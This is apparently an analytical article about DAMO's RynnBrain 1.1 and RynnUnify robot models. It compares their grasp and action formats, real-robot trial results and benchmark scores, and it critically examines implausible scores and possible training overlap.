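The February version of RynnBrain represented a grasp with eight numbers, the coordinates of a tilted rectangle's four corners. Version 1.1 uses three numbers, which give the horizontal and vertical position of the grasp's centre and the angle of the line between the gripper's two fingers. For an upright mug handle, the fingers would close from the left and right, so that line would be horizontal.

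The new format drops the rectangle's size, which depends partly on the gripper and on the annotators' rules. It leaves the depth, the direction of approach and the width of the gripper's opening to the robot's own software.

The 2.6 million training samples came largely from simulated grasps. DAMO rendered each grasp as an image and discarded views in which the object was cut off, hidden or too far away for anyone to judge the grasp. Li and colleagues show good examples, such as a different contact point when a mug is upside down, but give no score because the field has no standard measure for this task.

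The 2B and 9B models can also draw a box in three dimensions around an object in a single picture. The answer has nine numbers: three for the box's centre, three for its size and three for its orientation. The model needs to know the camera's focal length f, because an object's width in the picture follows this rule:

width in pixels = f × real width ÷ distance

If the focal length f is 1,000 pixels, a mug 10 centimetres wide spans 100 pixels at one metre. A 20-centimetre pot spans the same number of pixels at two metres, as does the mug at half a metre if f is 500 pixels. Knowing f rules out the last case, but to distinguish the mug from the pot, the model also needs information about the usual size of such objects.

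DAMO combined two collections of training data for this. One covers about 12,000 object categories, with boxes that software estimated from 2D images. The other has exact boxes from a simulator but only 928 objects. On SUN RGB-D, an indoor-scene test, the 9B model scored 41.1 and the 2B model 34.3, compared with 48.3 for Google's first Gemini Robotics-ER.

On WildDet3D-Bench, the 9B model scored 23.4, narrowly beating a specialised detector's 22.6. Li and colleagues point out that the detector had trained on data from the benchmark's domain. But RynnBrain had also trained on WildDet3D data, so the domain was not new to it either.

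### One list of actions for three robots

RynnBrain-VLA describes every robot's movements with the same list of 81 numbers. A mask switches off the places that a particular robot doesn't use. DAMO used the list with three robots:

| Part of the list | Places | Astribot S1 | Tianji-Wuji | Unitree G1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arm joints | 14 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Position and rotation of the arm's end | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
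| Grippers | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hands | 40 | 0 | 40 | 14 |
| Torso | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Head | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 81 | 23 | 54 | 14 |

The G1 is a humanoid that has to keep its balance, so the model also gives it 64 numbers outside the list. A separate controller called SONIC turns these into whole-body movements.

Qwen-RobotManip uses a similar list of 80 numbers, but it also converts movements into the camera's point of view, which made skills much easier to transfer between robots. DAMO's list only gives comparable parts the same places in the list. The Astribot and the Tianji-Wuji both use the 14 arm-joint places, but bending the third joint by 20 degrees may move the two robots' hands in quite different directions. The model has to learn that difference from the recordings.

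The model predicts 32 steps at a time and starts on the next prediction after five. The arm keeps following the old prediction until the new one is ready, and a sudden change between them could make it jerk. DAMO therefore uses real-time chunking, a method from earlier work on action models. It steers the new prediction to agree with the steps the robot is about to finish, then gradually relaxes that constraint. A second loop fills in the gaps between steps and sends commands to the motors 200 times a second.

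### Sixty attempts on real robots

DAMO compared the action models on three long tasks, with 20 attempts at each. In one task, the Astribot had to pour petals from a container and check that it was empty. In another, it had to pour wine into a glass. The Tianji-Wuji had to pick up spatulas with its many-jointed hands. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed every step.

The table converts DAMO's percentages to counts. Its last column gives the probability, from Fisher's exact test, of a gap from RynnBrain-VLA at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good.

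| Model | Petals | Wine | Spatulas | Total of 60 | Probability by chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RynnBrain-VLA, trained separately for each task | 17 | 16 | 19 | 52 (86.7%) | – |
| RynnBrain-VLA, trained jointly | 17 | 19 | 19 | 55 (91.7%) | 56% |
| Same recipe on a Qwen base | 13 | 13 | 10 | 36 (60.0%) | 0.2% |
| Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 | 15 | 13 | 16 | 44 (73.3%) | 11% |
| Physical Intelligence's π0.5 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 39 (65.0%) | 1% |

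The Qwen comparison is the most important because both models had the same demonstrations, settings and number of training steps. The lead of 16 successes in 60 attempts is hard to explain by luck, whereas February's lead of five in 30 could easily have been chance. DAMO therefore now has good evidence that training on places and objects helps a model learn to move an arm.

More than half of that lead came from the spatula task. On the other two tasks, RynnBrain-VLA succeeded in 33 of 40 attempts and the Qwen version in 26, a gap that chance would produce about 13% of the time. The statistical test also accounts only for chance variation between attempts, not between training runs. Retraining the same model can produce a better or worse robot, and DAMO reports only one result for each model and task.

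Chance also doesn't readily explain the lead over π0.5, but it could explain the lead over GR00T N1.7. DAMO tested GR00T on the G1 robot as well, which had to pull out a chair. RynnBrain-VLA succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts and GR00T in 15, a difference that could again be due to chance.

Li and colleagues suggest that different robots can "teach each other", because the jointly trained model did best. But it had only three more successes than the separate models, all three in pouring wine. The result does show that one model can serve several robots and tasks without an obvious loss, so a company would not have to maintain a separate model for each.

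### Better spatial scores and a loss on ERQA

RynnBrain 1.1 improved most on questions that require combining several views of a scene:

| Benchmark | RynnBrain 8B (February) | RynnBrain 1.1 9B | RynnBrain 1.1 122B | Qwen3.5 122B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VSI-Bench | 71.0 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 66.6 | 48.8 |
| MMSI | 39.6 | 47.0 | 52.0 | 9.2 | 49.2 |
| MindCube | 56.6 | 86.9 | 89.6 | 30.8 | 70.8 |
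| RefSpatial-Bench | 59.2 | 67.2 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 65.5 |
| ERQA | 46.8 | 47.5 | 54.3 | 62.0 | 70.5 |

The 30-point rise on MindCube is large enough to suggest that the model was trained on similar questions. DAMO's training mix includes data from the SenseNova-SI project, whose 8B model scored 92.1 on this benchmark. That data may have included such questions, but the published list of datasets doesn't show whether it did.

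The 9B model scored 69.1 on RoboSpatial, below the 73.1 of February's 8B model. Its pointing score rose to 69.7 from the earlier model's 60.1, but its score on questions with verbal answers fell to 68.0 from 80.0.

The loss on ERQA is more serious. DAMO's training raised Qwen3.5's score by 9.3 points at 2B and 6.0 at 9B, but the 122B score fell by 7.7 points, or about 31 of the 400 questions. A large general model already answers many such questions well, and further training on places and objects can make it worse at them. Some of the drop may come from different test settings, because DAMO ran the 9B Qwen model itself but seems to have taken the 122B Qwen model's score from another source.

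A developer who wants the largest model to interpret a scene and decide what to do might therefore be better off with plain Qwen3.5, though RynnBrain is better at locating things precisely.

### Does plain Qwen3.5 get worse as it grows?

Li and colleagues argue more broadly from these results that general models get worse at demanding spatial reasoning as they grow, and that robot training reverses the trend. They report that performance on such tasks rises by 38.6% between the smallest and largest models for RynnBrain, and falls by 39.2% for Qwen3.5.

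Those percentages match the average of just two benchmarks, MMSI and MindCube. For Qwen3.5, the average goes from (28.3 + 37.5) ÷ 2 = 32.9 to (9.2 + 30.8) ÷ 2 = 20.0. Its scores on DAMO's other main benchmarks rise with size:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 122B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMSI | 28.3 | 13.4 | 9.2 |
| MindCube | 37.5 | 33.1 | 30.8 |
| VSI-Bench | 44.1 | 61.0 | 66.6 |
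| RefSpatial-Bench | 30.0 | 37.3 | 69.3 |
| ERQA | 33.0 | 41.5 | 62.0 |

The MMSI scores are too low to be believable. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed blindly would score about 25. *SpatialBrain* (2026) gives the number of questions as 1,000, and the standard deviation of a guesser's score is then

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0137, or about 1.4 points.

A score of 9.2 is more than 11 standard deviations below the score expected from guessing, so a lack of spatial understanding alone would not explain it. Either the large Qwen model systematically chose wrong answers, or the scoring software failed to recognise most of its answers and marked them wrong.

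A score from another group supports the second explanation. *S-Agent 2.0* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 36.5 for Qwen3.5-9B on the same benchmark, where DAMO lists 13.4. If DAMO's software counted only some answers, and those were as accurate as the rest, it counted about 37% of them (13.4 ÷ 36.5). Replacing 13.4 with 36.5 removes the decline, because the 9B model's two-benchmark average becomes 34.8, slightly higher than the 2B model's.

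Qwen3.5's long reasoning may be the cause. If a model reaches its length limit before it gives an option, the software finds no answer to score.

Long reasoning alone is very unlikely to have made the model this much worse. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that asking the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason step by step lowered its MindCube score by about four points and changed its MMSI score by less than one point.

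Li and colleagues suggest instead that larger models rely too much on knowledge learned from language, which overrides the visual input. That could lower a score towards chance level, but only a very consistent error would lower it to 9.2.

In tests by others, larger Qwen3.5 models mostly score higher. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), accuracy on claims about spatial relations rose from 55.8 at 4B to 59.3 at 9B and 62.5 at 27B, and five of the six measures improved over that range. *SpatialMind* (2026) reports 48.1 for the 4B model and 52.6 for the 9B. On *AirGroundBench* (2026), which combines aerial and ground views, the 27B model scored 52.5 and the 397B scored 55.2.

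This doesn't prove that a larger Qwen3.5 is better at every spatial task. In *Spatial Harness* (2026), the 27B model apparently scored 33.4 on MMSI without tools, slightly below Gong and colleagues' figure for the 9B. The decline on MindCube also remains, but random guessing scores roughly a third on that benchmark, so all three Qwen models were near that level and had little room to fall.

DAMO's table has another suspicious score, 10.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on MindCube. In February, DAMO had scored the older GPT-5.2 at 61.7. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) found GPT-5.4 the best of the models that answered its spatial questions in words. Here too, missing answers are a more plausible explanation for the low score than a sharp drop in ability.

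RynnBrain still beats Qwen3.5 on MMSI after the correction, but its lead at 9B shrinks from 33.6 points to 10.5. The Gemini 3 Pro scores on these two benchmarks look sound. *Spatial-TTT* (2026) reports 63.9 on a smaller version of MindCube, not far from DAMO's 70.8.

According to the July report, even the largest Qwen3.5 is worse at locating things than the smallest RynnBrain. This is true of the average over six tests, but four of those are parts of DAMO's own benchmark. On the two public tests, Qwen3.5-122B beat RynnBrain 1.1-2B, scoring 69.3 to 58.5 on RefSpatial-Bench and 59.8 to 59.6 on RoboSpatial's pointing questions.

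### RynnBrain on a public leaderboard

Embodied Arena, a public leaderboard for robot models, gives a less flattering picture of the July version. *ABot-ER* (2026), from Alibaba's map business Amap, collects its scores for both RynnBrain versions in a comparison with Amap's own new planning model. These are the averages:

| Type of test | RynnBrain 8B | RynnBrain 1.1 9B | Nvidia Cosmos 3 Nano | ABot-ER 9B |
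|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Understanding scenes (7 tests) | 59.3 | 59.9 | 56.4 | 63.9 |
| Planning (3) | 26.6 | 23.9 | 37.4 | 41.6 |
| Pointing (2) | 42.2 | 39.3 | 52.6 | 67.1 |
| All 12 | 48.3 | 47.5 | 51.0 | 58.8 |

RynnBrain 1.1 improved on six of the 12 tests and got worse on the other six, and its overall average fell slightly. The leaderboard supports the gains DAMO reported on VSI-Bench, showing a rise from 67.6 to 71.6, but the model did not make similar gains in most other skills. The largest loss was on RoboVQA, a set of questions about videos of robots and people at work, where the score fell from 64.3 to 50.6.

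RynnBrain 1.1 was weakest at planning. It completed 5% and 10% of the tasks in two simulated households where a model has to choose actions one after another. DAMO's February results, with a person acting as the robot, were much better, but they came from a separate planner trained on those tasks, while the leaderboard tested the general 9B model.

ABot-ER's lead should be discounted somewhat because Amap's team had converted about 47,000 training samples to the exact answer format of VABench-Point, one of the two pointing tests. ABot-ER scored 63.3 on that test, while RynnBrain 1.1 scored 8.4. On the other pointing test, RynnBrain 1.1 scored 70.2, almost the same as ABot-ER. RynnBrain's result depended heavily on the test, as it had in the earlier comparison by Ruan and colleagues.

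Other teams have so far used RynnBrain mainly as a comparison for their own models. The July report thanks Wuji Tech for lending hardware but names no customer.

### A successor built on an Nvidia model

On 23 November, DAMO presented its next model, this time based on Cosmos 3, which Nvidia had introduced in June. *RynnUnify* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the 16-billion-parameter model. Half of it is a reasoning model and the other half generates video. Nvidia had itself built its earlier planning models on Alibaba's Qwen.

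RynnUnify plans by generating video of each step. Its reasoning half uses the current image of the scene to write the next step and describe how the image should change, and its video half generates a clip of that change. The last frame of the clip becomes the starting point for the following step. To keep the generated scene consistent, the model retains four earlier frames, always including the first, and the end of the previous clip.

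On a new DAMO benchmark of 200 household scenes, RynnUnify scored 54.8 for such plans and Cosmos 3 Nano scored 45.1. GPT-5.6 combined with a video generator from the Chinese company MiniMax scored 65.7. An OpenAI model graded the clips, and Zhu and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether high scores correlate with good results on a robot.

The model can also decide whether to use a video to answer a question. After reinforcement learning, its average on a second DAMO benchmark rose from 44.0 to 50.0. About 85% of that gain came from two of the ten tasks, marking where an object should go and predicting what happens to a pile when someone removes an object. Scores for position, distance and size fell slightly. The comparison can't separate the benefit of the videos from that of the extra training.

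RynnUnify controls a robot by running a single step of video generation and deriving the arm's movements from the unfinished result, which avoids most of the delay of generating a full video. In three tasks on the Astribot, with 20 attempts at each, it succeeded in 28 of 60 attempts, compared with 16 for GR00T N1.7 and 15 for π0.5. If RynnUnify and GR00T were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

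One of those tasks tested memory directly. The robot had to lift a bowl and put it down exactly three times, then pick up a spoon. The scene looked much the same after each round, so the robot had to keep count. RynnUnify succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts and π0.5 in 8, so RynnUnify's use of earlier pictures made no clear difference here.

RynnUnify averaged 57.9 on ten tests of understanding, below the 61.2 of February's RynnBrain-8B, so it doesn't simply replace RynnBrain. Zhu and colleagues' main tables leave out July's RynnBrain 1.1. On MindCube, RynnUnify scored 44.2 without generating video, about half of RynnBrain 1.1's 86.9.

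### RynnBrain's position by December 2026

RynnBrain 1.1 remains one of the strongest open models of its size at spatial reasoning, but newer general models have overtaken it on at least one test where DAMO claimed first place. In July, its 122B version scored 52.0 on MMSI, the highest in DAMO's comparison. By October, Gong and colleagues listed 53.2 for GPT-5.6, 60.0 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 71.0 for GPT-6. Even Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a general model less than a quarter the size of the 122B RynnBrain, reached 50.4.

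The same researchers raised Qwen3.8-27B to 66.5 without training it. They gave it tools that reconstruct a scene in 3D, outline objects and store each one's position under a name, so the model can query distances and directions as needed. With the tools, it also scored 88.3 on MindCube, between the scores of RynnBrain's 9B and 122B versions. This method takes many steps, so a model like RynnBrain may still be better for a robot that needs a quick answer.

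Google's current position is harder to judge. RynnBrain 1.1-122B beat Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on VSI-Bench, MindCube and RefSpatial-Bench and roughly matched it on ERQA (54.3 to 54.8). But Google has since replaced that model with Gemini Robotics ER 2, and DAMO's main comparisons in November include no Google model.

Nvidia is the closest rival, because Cosmos 3 comes in similar sizes and DAMO has tested all of them. RynnBrain 1.1-122B beat the 32B Cosmos 3 Super by 14 points on VSI-Bench and by 3 on ERQA, although Cosmos 3 Super did slightly better on RoboSpatial's verbal questions. The smaller Cosmos 3 Nano is ahead of RynnBrain 1.1-9B on the Embodied Arena averages because it plans and points better. Cosmos 3 also generates video, which RynnBrain 1.1 can't do.

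HY-Embodied 0.5, a Chinese planning model from Tencent, scored 62.3 on ERQA, compared with RynnBrain's 54.3, but scored lower than RynnBrain on VSI-Bench, MMSI and MindCube.

Competition is just as strong in action models. In July, Xiaomi published Xiaomi-Robotics-1, trained on more than 100,000 hours of real robot recordings. On RoboCasa365, a simulator of household tasks, it completed 57.1% of long tasks of a kind it had trained on and 32.1% of new ones. RynnUnify completed 52.0% and 50.0%, so it did much better on unfamiliar tasks. However, Zhu and colleagues took the rivals' figures from published reports. When they ran 20 selected tasks themselves, RynnUnify led the next best system by only nine successes in 200 attempts.

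PrismWAM, from a team led by Li Yiming of Tsinghua University, is designed to need less robot data. It identifies the task from colour images but predicts movement from depth alone. A mug's colour helps to identify it, for example, but pouring depends on the distance to its rim. According to 机器之心's *RoboTwin第一、RoboDojo领跑* (2026), the model was first on the official RoboTwin 2.0 leaderboard on 23 October, with an average success rate of 83.7% on 50 simulated two-armed tasks. The team started from a pretrained video model and trained the part that reads depth on about 2,300 hours of depth data, but did no general pretraining on robot movements.
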